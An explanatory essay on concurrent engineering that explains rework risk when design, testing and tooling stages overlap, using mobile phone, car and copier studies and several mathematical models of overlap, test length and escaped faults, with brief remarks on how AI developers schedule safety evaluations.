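# Concurrent engineering and the rework risk of overlapping design and testing stages

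## What overlapping stages means, and where rework comes from

In concurrent engineering, a product development team starts a later stage before an earlier stage it depends on has finished. In sequential development, the team completes each stage before starting the next. Overlapping stages can bring a product to market sooner, but the people who start early are working from information that may still change, and when it does, they have to redo some of their work.

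### One product, two schedules

Mobile phone development in the mid-2000s shows the difference. Qian (2009) studied handset projects at a Chinese design company for *Structuring NPD Processes*, a thesis on scheduling tests in new product development (NPD). Such a phone starts as a concept, which customers judge from drawings or digital mock-ups. In detail design, engineers lay out the circuit board, shape the mechanical parts and write the software. Design evaluation tests follow. At this company, experienced engineers reviewed the drawings and the team tried dozens of working samples from temporary moulds. Outside suppliers then made the production tooling, the moulds that shape the phone's parts in the factory. Finally, physical prototypes went through more than 100 different system tests over about 15 weeks before volume production.

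On a sequential schedule, the suppliers would receive the drawings only after the design evaluation tests had ended, when the engineers had removed most of the faults. In the five projects that Qian analysed, the engineers sent drawings to the suppliers and pressed them to begin while the tests were still running. The tests lasted 12 working days on average.

One fault in the company's records was a whistle. The microphone's rubber holder sat inside the housing, and sound looped between the speaker and the microphone. The fix was to extend the holder to the surface of the housing. A change like this requires some redrawing if no supplier has started on the affected parts, but once a supplier has cut a mould to the old drawing, someone has to alter the mould as well.

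The *overlap* is the period in which a later stage runs before the earlier stage it depends on has finished. Defence sources call it "concurrency". The *upstream stage* supplies information that the *downstream stage* uses. In this example, the upstream stage is testing the detail design, which corrects the drawings, and the downstream stage is tooling. Drawings sent to a supplier before the tests end are *preliminary information*, meaning upstream output passed on before it is final. *Rework* is work repeated because the information it was based on changed or proved wrong.

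Two more terms help explain why the same head start causes little rework in one project and a great deal in another. *Evolution* is how quickly upstream information approaches its final value. It was fairly fast in the phone projects, where the design evaluation tests led to 50 modifications over 12 days and the engineers had made 32 of them by the end of the fourth day. *Sensitivity* is how much downstream work has to be redone when upstream information changes. For example, changing the shape of the phone's housing may mean reworking the moulds, while correcting its software does not. Both ideas come from *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997), one of several mathematical treatments of how much to overlap.

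### Why firms took up overlap

The economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues had published statistics on overlapping stages by 1971. Managers outside Japan began to study the practice closely in the 1980s, because Japanese manufacturers were bringing out new products faster than their Western competitors.

Takeuchi and Nonaka (1986), in *The New New Product Development Game*, looked at six products from Fuji-Xerox, Canon, Honda and NEC. They likened sequential development to a relay race, in which one group of specialists hands the baton to the next, and took NASA's phased planning system as the typical case. They contrasted this with rugby, where the whole team moves up the field together, passing the ball back and forth. In such a project, engineers may start to design the product before all the feasibility test results are in. Fuji-Xerox inherited a phased system from its parent company,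 then cut the phases from six to four and let each run into the next. It called this arrangement "sashimi", after the overlapping slices of raw fish on a plate. Its FX-3500 copier took 29 months to develop, compared with 38 for an earlier model.

Nine months is a large saving, but overlap was not the only reason for it. Fuji-Xerox also put the whole team in one large room and involved suppliers from the start. Takeuchi and Nonaka had chosen the products they studied partly for their success in the market. They doubted that the approach would suit aerospace projects, which are too big for everyone to talk face to face, or projects that depend on a revolutionary invention. Some team members recorded 100 hours of overtime a month at the peak.

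*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) compared 29 car development projects at 20 companies. The Japanese projects took 42.6 months on average from concept to market, the American ones 61.9 and the European ones 62.6. About a year of the gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the cars and in how much of the engineering each project team did itself. The Japanese firms typically began to design dies, the tools that press body panels into shape, before the first prototype was complete, and began to cut them before the last prototype was complete. American and European firms waited for the prototype in both cases. Overlap was again only part of the explanation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* lists five factors in Clark and Fujimoto's account of the Japanese lead, including the skilful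 use of suppliers.

Saving months of development time mattered because delays were expensive. Clark and colleagues roughly estimated that each day of delay to a very successful car could cost its maker nearly $1 million in profit. By the time of Qian's thesis, overlapping stages had become a common way to develop products.

### Tests can stand on either side

When testing is the downstream stage, it examines a design that is still changing, so the preliminary information is the design itself. Clark and colleagues found that Japanese car makers began testing with prototypes that were imperfect but representative enough of the final car, while European firms regarded their prototypes as perfect by that point. American prototypes were often not representative enough. The risk of testing early is that engineers change the design afterwards, so the results apply to a version that won't be built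 and the rework consists of running the test again.

The test may also be the upstream stage, with later work starting before its results are complete. Suppliers worked this way when they cut moulds during the phone's design evaluation tests, as did the engineers in Takeuchi and Nonaka's example who did not wait for the feasibility tests. In this case the design under test may be quite settled. The preliminary information is the test result, and any rework is to what people have built in the meantime.

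In *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design*, Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) point out that designers gradually narrow the range a value may take, while testers reveal a value the design already has, which may lie well outside the range the designers expected. A long test can run uneventfully for weeks and then produce its important result near the end.

The same test is often downstream of one stage and upstream of another. The phone's design evaluation tests, for example, were downstream of detail design and upstream of tooling. The risk a company takes when it "tests in parallel with development" therefore depends on whether the product can change after the test or other work can go ahead before the result.

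### When overlap saves time

For a test that stands upstream, Tahera and colleagues, who studied a maker of diesel engines, give a simple condition. Let the test last *d_t* days. Downstream work starts *d_e* days after the test begins, and the early start later causes *d_x* days of rework. Overlap saves time only if

*d_e* + *d_x* < *d_t*.

If the downstream work needs *d_d* days when nothing goes wrong, the two stages take *d_t* + *d_d* in sequence and *d_e* + *d_d* + *d_x* with overlap. The downstream work cancels, so the saving is *d_t* − *d_e* − *d_x*. Overlapping therefore saves time only if the rework, *d_x*, is shorter than the overlap, *d_t* − *d_e*.

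In this example, a 57-day test is followed by 56 days of redesign, roughly the engine maker's figures for one long endurance test. Its engineers thought that starting the redesign on day 28 might lead to up to 14 days of rework. The last two rows of the table use invented figures to show how the time saved by overlapping can disappear.

| Redesign starts (*d_e*) | Rework (*d_x*) | *d_e* + *d_x* | Redesign finishes | Against the sequence |
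|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 57, no overlap | 0 days | 57 | Day 113 | – |
| Day 28 | 14 days | 42 | Day 98 | 15 days saved |
| Day 28 | 35 days | 63 | Day 119 | 6 days lost |
| Day 7 | 52 days | 59 | Day 115 | 2 days lost |

With a start on day 28, the overlapped schedule breaks even at 29 days of rework. The figures from Tahera and colleagues do not support their remark that 14 days could make the overlapped schedule the longer one. In the last row, the team starts three weeks earlier than in the second row but finishes 17 days later, because it starts when the test has produced almost no information.

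The condition concerns calendar time, not the amount of work. In the second row, the team finishes 15 days sooner but spends 70 days on redesign instead of 56, a quarter more. The condition also assumes that downstream work is still going on when the last test results arrive. If the redesign took only 20 days, a team that started on day 28 would be done by day 48 and would have to wait for the test to end before dealing with any late findings. With 14 days of rework, it would finish on day 71, compared with day 77 in sequence. The saving would shrink from 15 days to 6.

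In practice, the manager has to choose the starting day, *d_e*, before knowing *d_x*. The amount of rework becomes clear only afterwards, so the choice rests on a guess about what the rest of the test will show, and that guess can be badly wrong. In *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, a study of a German car maker, Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002) put the rework that comes from relying on preliminary information at up to half of total engineering capacity.

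Teams have some influence over the risk of rework. Clark and colleagues distinguished two ways of passing on information. In the batch mode, the upstream group hands over everything at the end, so anyone downstream who starts early has to work from assumptions. In the dialogue mode, the upstream group releases information gradually, and the downstream group responds with its own needs and objections. The dialogue mode makes people less likely to build on something their colleagues already doubt.

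### Rework and escaped faults

Overlap does not cause all the work that follows a bad test result. Tahera and colleagues distinguish redesign needed because a test exposed a flaw from redesign needed only because people started work too soon. The phone's microphone holder would have needed a new drawing on any schedule, so only altering a mould that a supplier had already cut would count towards *d_x*.

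*d_x* also leaves out faults that nobody finds. If the test misses a fault, nobody repeats any work, so *d_x* stays small and the overlap appears to have worked. An *escaped fault* is one that a stage's tests miss and that passes to the next stage or to users. Rework takes up the project's own time and shows in the schedule, whereas an escaped fault does no harm at first and later affects whoever receives it.

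The amount of rework on the whistling phone depends on when the fault is found. If the design evaluation tests catch the whistle on the second day, before any supplier has begun, the engineers only have to change a drawing. If the tests catch it on the tenth day, when the mould is half cut, some of the work has to be redone. If they miss it, the supplier completes the mould as drawn, and the whistle may not be found until the system tests weeks later. The company then has to alter a finished tool, which is a larger piece of rework. If the system tests also miss the whistle, it goes unnoticed until buyers hear it.

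Overlap can let faults through in two ways, depending on whether the test is the downstream or the upstream stage. When the test is downstream, engineers may introduce a fault after the design has passed. Even though the test was sound, the fault escapes unless someone tests again. When the test is upstream, its findings arrive after other people have committed time and money to the untested version. If they go back, they have to redo work. Tahera and colleagues warn that redesign without complete results may instead carry faults forward, or miss the chance to respond to a problem as it emerges.

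For this reason, the amount of rework a project records is a poor measure of how risky its overlap was. A lot of rework may mean that the team started too early or that its tests were good at finding faults, while very little may mean that the design was sound or the tests were weak. Counts of faults found later are also hard to interpret. The system tests in Qian's phone projects led to 261 modifications, five times as many as the design evaluation tests. Some of those faults will have slipped through from detail design and others will have arisen in tooling, but the total does not separate them. Qian's models therefore track the days of rework separately from the number of faults still in the product when testing ends. Only the days of rework enter the condition *d_e* + *d_x* < *d_t*.

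AI developers can face both kinds of overlap with safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in unwanted ways. They may run the evaluations while the model is still in training, or put the model to use before the evaluations are complete. Does this save them time, as it can in developing a car or a copier, or does it mainly delay the discovery of failures until the model is in use?

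## Mathematical models of how much to overlap

A manager who overlaps two stages has to choose when to start the second before knowing how much rework will follow. In the 1990s, operations researchers began to calculate this starting day instead of leaving it to judgement. Their models start from evolution and sensitivity.

### Evolution and sensitivity

In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney treat a piece of upstream information as a range that narrows over time. For example, the depth of a car door's outer panel might start as a range of 20 to 30 millimetres, narrow to between 24 and 26, and end at 25. Evolution is the speed of this narrowing. It is fast if most of the range disappears early, and slow if large changes still happen near the end of the upstream stage.

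Sensitivity is measured by the time the downstream stage needs to incorporate a change. For example, sensitivity is low if the die designers need a day to adjust to a two-millimetre shift in a panel, and high if they need three weeks.

Once both properties are known, an integer program (an optimisation in which some of the answers must be whole numbers) gives the number of times the upstream team should pass on information, and when each round of downstream work should begin, to finish the project as early as possible. The downstream team completes its whole task with the values it has, then repeats it with newer ones. Frequent updates keep the team close to the current design, but each update adds another round of work. Krishnan and colleagues tried the model on electronic pagers and car doors.

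The two properties are not always easy to quantify, so the framework also includes advice for the four extreme cases. Lin (2008) describes them in *Modeling and Analyzing Concurrent Processes for Project Performance Improvement*, a thesis based partly on mobile phone projects.

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow evolution** | Start downstream early on preliminary information and absorb the changes in later rounds ("iterative" overlapping) | Split the information and hand over the parts that are already final, or else work in sequence ("divisive") |
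| **Fast evolution** | Start downstream early and also fix the upstream values early ("distributive") | Fix the upstream values early and start downstream from those ("preemptive") |

When the upstream team fixes a value early, it gives up the improvements it would have made later. If evolution is fast, few of those improvements remain. The designs of the phones in Qian's thesis settled quickly, so according to the table, the team should fix the shape of the housing early and then cut the mould, while changes to the software continue.

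Some of this advice is no use when the upstream stage is a test. Two teams can agree to fix a dimension on day ten, but they can't decide the result of a test that is still running. If they stop the test early, any fault it would have found later stays in the product. Splitting the information still works, since a team can act on the results of a short test while a long endurance test continues.

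Lin objects that real projects are almost never at these extremes. If a project has moderately fast evolution and moderate sensitivity, its manager can get a direction from the table, but not the number of days to overlap.

### Changes that arrive at a rate

Loch and Terwiesch (1998), in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering*, replaced the narrowing range with a stream of engineering changes that arrive at random. The average rate of changes measures the uncertainty in the project, and the way the rate changes over time measures how quickly the upstream team resolves it. "Dependence" is how much each change harms the downstream task, and is similar to sensitivity. The two teams can hold meetings, which reduce rework but take time. The aim is to find the overlap and meeting schedule that bring the product to market soonest.

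In this model, greater uncertainty and dependence both reduce the best amount of overlap. A simplified case that leaves out meetings and keeps the rate of changes constant illustrates why.

Suppose the upstream team makes *μ* changes a day, and each one spoils a share *k* of the downstream work finished so far. The downstream team starts *x* days before the upstream stage ends. After *s* days it has finished *s* days of work, so the changes that arrive on that day spoil *kμs* days of work. Adding this up from *s* = 0 to *s* = *x* gives *kμx*²/2 days of rework. The early start gains *x* days, so the net saving is

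*x* − *kμx*²/2.

The gain grows in proportion to the overlap, but the rework grows with its square, because doubling the overlap doubles both the number of changes that arrive during it and the average amount of work each change spoils. The net saving is largest at *x* = 1/(*kμ*), where one more day of overlap would add one day of rework. It falls to zero at 2/(*kμ*), and any longer overlap loses time.

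If the upstream team makes two changes a day and each spoils 2% of the finished work, *kμ* is 0.04. The best overlap is then 25 days, which saves 12.5 days, and an overlap of 50 days saves nothing. With four changes a day, the best overlap would be 12.5 days, and an overlap of 25 days would save nothing.

### Work that is already spoiled

Lin found a fault in Loch and Terwiesch's model that the simplified formula shares. Both count every day since the downstream team started as good work, even though earlier changes have already spoiled some of it. If 60 changes arrive together on the last day of a 20-day overlap, and each spoils 2% of the 20 days of work, the formula gives 24 days of rework, which is more than the team has done.

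Lin instead keeps track of *P*, the downstream work that is finished and still valid. It grows by one day each day, and each change removes a share *k* of what is there:

d*P*/d*t* = 1 − *kμP*.

With a constant rate of changes, the valid work at the end of the overlap is

*P* = (1 − e^(−*kμx*)) / (*kμ*).

The team has to redo the other *x* − *P* days of work. If redoing a task takes as long as doing it the first time, the net saving is *x* − (*x* − *P*), or *P*. This is never negative, and it grows with the overlap towards a ceiling of 1/(*kμ*).

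The correction changes the advice. Lin concludes that when speed is the only goal and rework is no harder than the original work, the downstream team should start as early as it can. The team would otherwise spend that time waiting, so even if it has to redo everything, it finishes no later than if it had waited.

However, some rework, such as altering a finished mould, may take longer than doing the task correctly the first time. The last column of the table applies Lin's equation to a hypothetical case in which redoing a task takes twice as long as doing it. In all the columns, *kμ* is 0.04 and the downstream work is long enough to fill the overlap.

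| Overlap | Saving, simplified formula | Saving, Lin's equation | Saving, if rework takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8 days | 8.2 days | 6.5 days |
| 25 days | 12.5 days | 15.8 days | 6.6 days |
| 40 days | 8 days | 20.0 days | −0.1 days |
| 50 days | 0 days | 21.6 days | −6.8 days |
| 60 days | −12 days | 22.7 days | −14.5 days |

So once repairs become slow, there is again a limit to how much overlap is useful. In the last column, the best overlap is about 17 days. A manager should ask how hard it would be to undo the early work before fitting any curve of change rates.

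Rework takes labour even when it is quick. In Lin's version, a 50-day overlap shortens the schedule by about 22 days but adds about 28 days of work.

### The same changes, earlier or later

Assuming that changes arrive at a constant rate leaves out the effect of their timing. Suppose the stages overlap by 20 days and there are 40 changes, each of which spoils 2% of the downstream work done so far. If all 40 arrive at the start, there is no work to redo and the overlap saves the full 20 days. If they are spread evenly, the rework takes 8 days and the saving is 12. If they all arrive at the end, each adds 0.4 days of rework, for a total of 16 days, and the saving is 4. With Lin's correction, the savings differ less, at about 20, 14 and 9 days.

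Lin plots three ten-week overlaps that each have 100 changes in total and a *k* of 2%, but differ in when the changes occur. When the rate of changes falls steadily to zero, about 6.0 weeks of valid downstream work exist at the end. A constant rate leaves 4.3 weeks, and a rate that rises steadily from zero leaves 3.2. With the rising rate, valid work peaks at about 3.8 weeks during the seventh week, then shrinks because the team loses work faster than it produces it.

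The phone company in Lin's thesis had the favourable pattern. Lin estimated from the records of five projects that each design change affected 1.9% of the mould work done so far. The rate of changes started near 12 a day and fell below one a day by the end of the 12-day test and correction period. With those figures, Lin's equation gives 2.6 days of rework for a full 12-day overlap, a net saving of about 9.4 days.

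Test results may not follow this pattern. Tahera and colleagues warned that the important finding may come late. A rapid drop in the rate of design changes is therefore poor evidence about what a concurrent test will still reveal.

### How often to meet

The formulas so far assume that the downstream team learns of each change immediately and at no cost. At a chemical company Lin describes, however, an upstream engineer who wanted to change something had to submit a notice, and both teams then met to discuss the reasons and the cost before anyone issued new drawings. The engineers wanted fewer meetings so that they could get on with their work, but their managers wanted more of them to reduce rework.

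Loch and Terwiesch found that meetings should be frequent while the design is changing often and become rarer as it settles. More meetings are needed when uncertainty or dependence between the stages is greater. Weekly meetings throughout a project are therefore likely to be too rare at the beginning and too frequent at the end. They also found that the amount of overlap and the meeting schedule have to be chosen together. If one manager sets the overlap and another sets the meetings, the company will miss the fastest schedule, even if each manager chooses well given the other's choice.

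Information can also flow upstream, when downstream people find faults in the design. Ha and Porteus (1995), in *Optimal Timing of Reviews in Concurrent Design for Manufacturability*, modelled progress reviews between product designers and the process designers who work out how to manufacture the product. A review gives the process designers enough information to continue working in parallel. It also exposes flaws soon after the product designers introduce them, before much else depends on them. But each review takes time to set up.

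The best spacing between reviews depends on which benefit matters more. If parallel work matters more, the intervals should lengthen or shorten according to how much process work each day of product design makes possible. Suppose each day of product design gives the process designers a day and a half of work. A first review after four days then gives them six days of work, so the next review can come six days later, and the one after that nine days later. If each day of product design gave them less than a day of work, the intervals would shrink.

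When catching flaws is the main benefit, Ha and Porteus found that the intervals should vary only as far as the quality conditions do. A design team that introduces flaws at a steady rate should have evenly spaced reviews. An invented example shows how to calculate the interval. Each review costs 0.4 days, the team introduces a flaw every two days, and each day that a flaw goes unnoticed adds 0.1 days to the eventual redesign. With *q* days between reviews, a flaw waits *q*/2 days on average, so the daily cost is

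0.4/*q* + 0.5 × 0.1 × *q*/2.

The total time added by reviews and late discovery of flaws is lowest at *q* = 4, where each adds 0.1 days per day of work. Reviewing every two or eight days raises the total from 0.2 to 0.25 days per day of work. If flaws arose four times as often, the best interval would halve to two days.

Of these models, Ha and Porteus's gives the strongest reason to test alongside design. In it, overlap lets work start sooner and also reduces redesign, because people find flaws while they are still easy to correct. The reduction in redesign depends on the designers acting on what a review finds. If they leave the correction for later, the review takes up time and the flaw still becomes harder to correct.

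### Why faster resolution can mean less overlap

In Loch and Terwiesch's model, the best overlap may go up or down if the upstream team resolves uncertainty faster. This seems odd at first, because faster resolution leaves fewer changes to disturb the downstream team, so one would expect the best overlap only to go up.

Communication time can produce both results. When uncertainty resolves quickly, many of the changes come early, and a downstream team that has already started must keep stopping to hear about them. Suppose the upstream stage lasts 20 days and produces 40 changes, and the downstream team loses a fixed amount of time to each change, however much work it has finished. Under slow resolution the changes come at a steady two a day, while under fast resolution the rate starts at four a day and falls evenly to zero. A day of overlap is worthwhile only if the downstream team loses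 less than a day to that day's changes.

If each change takes a third of a day to absorb, the steady stream of changes takes up two-thirds of a day for every day of overlap. The downstream team still gains time, so it should start at once and overlap for all 20 days. With fast resolution, each of the first few days brings more than three changes, which take more than a day to absorb. The team should therefore wait until day 5, which reduces the best overlap to 15 days.

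If each change takes a whole day, the steady stream of changes adds two days of rework for every day of overlap, so the teams should work in sequence. With fast resolution, the rate drops below one change a day on day 15, and the downstream team can start then. Faster resolution therefore increases the best overlap in this example from zero to five days.

Fast resolution shortens the project in both cases, raising the saving from 6.7 to 7.5 days in the first and from zero to 2.5 days in the second. A shorter overlap can therefore be a sign of a well-run project, and a company that sets its managers a target for overlap may lead them to choose the wrong amount.

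### What a saved day is worth

Loch and Terwiesch looked for the shortest schedule. Lin also put a price on rework, which gives a useful rule for the starting day.

Consider the downstream work that a team would do on one particular day. If *N* more changes are still to come, and each spoils a share *k* of what remains, then about e^(−*kN*) of that day's work will survive. Starting one day earlier therefore saves e^(−*kN*) days on the calendar and adds 1 − e^(−*kN*) days of rework. Let *c_t* be the value of finishing a day sooner and *c_r* the cost of a day's rework. When rework is as fast as first-time work, the two balance at

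*kN* = ln(1 + *c_t*/*c_r*).

The downstream team should wait until the number of remaining changes has fallen to this *N*, or start at once if it is already lower. In Lin's phone data, a day of rework cost $350. If finishing a day sooner is also worth $350, *kN* is 0.69 and *N* is about 36. The suppliers should then start a little over a day into the 12-day period, after about 12 of the expected 49 changes have been made. If a day is worth more than about $1,000, they should start immediately, even if the uncertainty and the dependence are both 20% higher than Lin's estimates. The company's managers had relied on intuition and overlapped much less than this, and Lin judged their policy far from the best.

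Lin also found that briefly consulting the toolmakers during design could reduce the number of changes. Based on project records and the engineers' estimates, one day of consultation would cut the expected number from about 63 to 50, and a second day would remove only three or four more. These designers had usually worked on five or more similar projects and already knew most of what the toolmakers would tell them.

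The rule shows why overlap is so attractive in a race to market. As *c_t* grows, so does *N*, until almost no expected number of changes justifies waiting. At the nearly $1 million a day that Clark and colleagues estimated for a very successful car, rework costing a few hundred dollars a day hardly matters. However, the calculation compares the cost of a day's delay only with the cost of the project's own rework, and leaves out the cost of faults that reach the buyer.

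### Quality under a fixed deadline

*Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline* (Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues, 2001) models projects whose finishing date can't move, such as a software release that has already been announced or a car promised for a particular model year. Rework can't delay the product in these projects, so it takes time the team would have spent improving the product.

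In one model, two tasks, A and B, share a fixed amount of labour until the deadline. Performance is how well the product meets its requirements, for example the speed of a microprocessor or the number of bugs removed from a program. Work on A raises A's performance but lowers B's by a fraction of that gain, because B has to adapt, and work on B does the same to A. The team can spend some of the time on A alone, some on B alone and some on both, and aims for the highest total performance at the deadline with neither task below a minimum.

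Suppose a team has 100 days to work on two tasks. Each day of labour on one task adds one unit of performance to it and takes 0.2 units from the other, for a net gain of 0.8. The team ends with 80 units whether it spends 50 days on each task in turn or divides its labour equally between them for all 100 days. Because the amount of labour is fixed, overlap adds no working time, so it helps only if people are more productive when the tasks run together. If working in parallel makes them 10% more productive, the total rises to 88 units, while a 10% loss of productivity lowers it to 72.

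Joglekar and colleagues conclude from their model that concurrent work need not be the best strategy in many settings. That follows from the totals above, but their rule for choosing a strategy is less reliable. The rule is to work sequentially whenever each task progresses faster alone than alongside the other. But a task has all the labour when it runs alone and only part of it when it runs alongside another. In the example with 10% higher productivity, following the rule means working sequentially and getting 80 units, when working in parallel would give 88.

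Joglekar and colleagues tried the approach on a software project at a firm they call Softex. One team was building a web front end, and another was connecting it to customers' older systems. Both teams said that working at the same time slowed them down, so the recommendation was to work in sequence. This was practical because the project's architecture already limited how much one team's work affected the other's. The example illustrates how to gather the model's inputs. It does not test the model, because its details are "typical and plausible" and Joglekar and colleagues do not report how the project turned out under different schedules.

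Because the deadline in this model is fixed, rework from overlapping stages lowers performance on the launch date instead of delaying the launch. Shipping on time therefore doesn't show that a project avoided the effects of rework.

### How far the assumptions hold

All these calculations need estimates of quantities the manager has not yet observed. In the simplified formula, a manager who expects *kμ* to be 0.04 will choose an overlap of 25 days and hope to save 12.5. If the true value is 0.08, that overlap saves nothing, and if it is 0.12, the project loses 12.5 days. Overestimating *kμ* leads to a shorter overlap, which gives up part of the possible saving but does not make the project later than it would have been in sequence.

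Lin could estimate the change rate because the phone company made many similar handsets and recorded every modification. About 70% of its projects between 2004 and 2006 were derivatives of an existing design. Lin acknowledges that such data are often missing for completely new products, so the models work best when a project's unexpected problems resemble those of the previous project. An AI developer that tests a new model for an ability no earlier model had has a much weaker basis for such an estimate, because its past rate of findings may be little help in predicting the rate for the new model.

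The formulas also rely on averages, which suit a stream of many small changes, but a test may produce a single large one. For example, two 20-day overlaps can each have an expected rework of one day. In one, 20 changes arrive evenly and each spoils half a percent of the finished work, so every project loses about a day. In the other, there is a 5% chance that a test will reveal on its last day a fault that spoils everything, so 19 projects in 20 lose nothing and the other loses all 20 days of its early work. A model that minimises the average time treats the two overlaps alike. After several projects without trouble, a manager could easily come to believe that the second kind of overlap causes no rework.

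The models in this section also cover only two stages, and most of them let information about changes flow only from upstream to downstream. In a longer chain, a change in the first stage causes rework in the second, and that rework is a late change for the third. The third team may have already started work because an upstream design looked settled. The two-stage formulas leave out this extra rework, so they understate the risk of overlapping stages in a long chain. Researchers have since built models with more stages, but Lin notes that several of them require someone to estimate the amount or probability of rework directly, which is hard in practice.

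The most important assumption for testing is that rework can fully repair a mistake. In Loch and Terwiesch's model and in Lin's, a late discovery adds days of work, after which the product is as good as it would have been if the problem had been found earlier. Lin takes the required quality as given and minimises time and cost. This is reasonable for a drawing or a half-cut mould, but not for harm that no later work can undo. The formulas also omit faults that testing misses, because those faults cause no rework. If an AI developer deploys a model before its safety evaluation is complete, and the model does serious damage in the meantime, subtracting days of rework from days of overlap does not measure that damage.

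## Models that also decide how long to test

The overlap formulas take the length of the test as given. A manager who is short of time can also stop testing sooner, which has a different effect from starting the next stage sooner. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal testing strategies in overlapped design process*, put both decisions into one model, and Qian derives it in full in the thesis on phone development. The manager makes three choices:

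- *t_1*, how long to test the upstream design
- *t_2*, how long to test the product after the downstream stage
- *t_s*, how many days after the upstream tests begin to start the downstream work.

In the phone projects, *t_1* was the length of the design evaluation tests, *t_2* the length of the system tests, and *t_s* the day suppliers began the moulds.

### How many faults a test leaves

The model assumes that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still in the design. If the design starts with *u* faults and the constant of proportionality is *b* per day, then after *t* days the testers have found and corrected *u*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) of them, and *u*e^(−*bt*) remain.

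Qian fitted this curve to the company's records. A "fault" here is one dimension of the design that has to change, so moving a single slot can count as six. For the design evaluation tests, *u* was 52 and *b* was 0.23 a day, so the number of remaining faults halved every three days. About 3.3 were left after the usual 12 days. The system tests began with about 321 faults, and their number fell more slowly, at a rate of 0.12 a week. About 53 faults were left when the tests ended after 15 weeks, according to the fitted curve.

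### What an early start costs

Each upstream correction spoils a share *k* of the downstream work done so far, as in Loch and Terwiesch's model. To get the total rework, Qian multiplies each day's corrections by *k* and by the work the suppliers have done by then, and adds up the results from day *t_s* to day *t_1*:

*R* = *ku_1* × [e^(−*b_1t_s*)/*b_1* − (*t_1* − *t_s* + 1/*b_1*) × e^(−*b_1t_1*)].

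Qian put *k* at 0.013. If the suppliers start on the day the tests start, *t_s* is zero and

*R* = 0.676 × [4.35 − 16.35 × 0.0633] ≈ 2.2 days.

The suppliers begin 12 days sooner than in a sequential project and lose 2.2 days to rework, so the moulds are ready 9.8 days sooner. The rework is small because most corrections come early. The true amount of rework may be slightly lower, since this formula counts some spoiled work twice, the same flaw that Lin found in Loch and Terwiesch's formula.

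In practice, the company's suppliers began only one or two days before the tests ended. Starting two days before the end causes about 0.02 days of rework, so the company saved at most two days and could have saved nearly eight more. Like Lin, Qian judged this far from optimal.

### What stopping early costs

In the model, each fault that the upstream tests miss spoils a share *k* of all the downstream tasks. Making the tooling involved 740 tasks, so one missed fault spoils about 9.6 of them.

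| Upstream tests | Faults missed | Downstream tasks spoiled | Extra faults entering system tests | Extra faults reaching buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 13.1 | 126 | 74 | 12 |
| 12 days | 3.3 | 32 | 19 | 3 |
| 18 days | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | 1 |

The fourth column is smaller than the third because the toolmakers would have got some of the spoiled tasks wrong anyway, and Qian counts each wrong task only once. The fitted figures imply that the toolmakers themselves introduced about 302 of the 321 faults. The last column assumes 15 weeks of system tests, which remove 83% of the faults present.

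If *a_2* is the number of faults the toolmakers introduce and *w_2* is the number of downstream tasks, the number of faults that reach buyers is

*N* = [*a_2* + *k*(*w_2* − *a_2*) × *u_1*e^(−*b_1t_1*)] × e^(−*b_2t_2*).

This formula does not include the starting day, *t_s*, so for given test lengths, buyers receive the same number of faults whether the suppliers start on day 0 or day 12, and only the rework differs. In this model, faults escape because testing is too short or too weak, not because of overlap itself. A team that overlaps fully and tests for 12 days gains 9.8 days with no loss of quality, while one that works in sequence but cuts the tests to 6 days gains only 6 days and lets about nine more faults reach buyers.

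That result depends on the suppliers making every upstream correction immediately and properly. If they overlooked one correction in 20, between two and three faults that the engineers had already fixed would stay in the moulds and could spoil up to 23 tasks, compared with the 32 spoiled by faults that the tests miss. Suppliers who wait for the final drawings have no such corrections to overlook. The model also does not account for people hiding faults when a schedule is at risk, or managers cutting a test short because the moulds are already half finished.

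### Why overlap favours longer upstream tests

To choose *t_1*, *t_2* and *t_s* together, Qian minimises the total cost

*C* = *c_t*(*t_s* + *t_2* + *R*) + *c_1t_1* + *c_2t_2* + *c_rR* + *c_qN*.

Here *c_t* is the cost of a day's delay, which the company's managers estimate at up to $5,000. A day of testing costs $500 upstream (*c_1*) and $1,100 downstream (*c_2*), a day of rework costs $700 (*c_r*), and each fault that reaches buyers costs $3,000 (*c_q*).

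The delay term contains *t_s* but not *t_1*, so once the suppliers have started, another day of upstream testing delays the launch only through the rework it causes. Suppose a day's delay costs $1,000 and the manager is considering extending the upstream tests from 12 days to 18. With 15 weeks of system tests to follow, the extension would keep about 2.3 faults from reaching buyers, a benefit worth about $7,000. In a sequential project, it would cost $3,000 in testing and $6,000 in delay, which is more than the benefit. If the suppliers start when the tests start, the extension is worthwhile because it costs the same $3,000 in testing but only about $800 for an extra half-day of rework.

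Qian proves for the general case that the best overlapped plan spends at least as much time on upstream testing as the best sequential plan, and no more time on downstream testing, because fewer upstream faults are left to find downstream. If a day of testing costs at least as much downstream as upstream, as it did at this company, overlapping does not reduce total testing time.

The next table applies the model to the phone company's figures, assuming six working days a week.

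| Cost of a day's delay | Best sequential plan: upstream tests, system tests | Best overlapped plan: upstream tests, system tests | Faults reaching buyers under either plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11.7 days, 111 days | 15.8 days, 109 days | 35 |
| $3,000 | 10.9 days, 78 days | 18.5 days, 75 days | 68 |
| $5,000 | 10.6 days, 59 days | 20.0 days, 55 days | 102 |

In each row, the overlapped plan finishes about 11 days sooner and lets the same number of faults through. That number depends on when the manager stops the system tests. It pays to continue as long as the faults found in a day would have cost more than the day itself, so the best stopping point is

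*N* = (*c_t* + *c_2*) / (*b_2c_q*).

When a day's delay costs $1,000, the manager should stop testing with 35 faults left. Testers are then finding 0.7 faults a day, worth $2,100, which equals the day's cost in testing and delay. When a day's delay costs $5,000, the manager should stop with 102 faults left, so nearly three times as many reach buyers. A company under great time pressure should therefore test longer upstream, where testing barely delays the launch, and cut its tests of the finished product. Overlapping the stages does not add to the faults that reach buyers.

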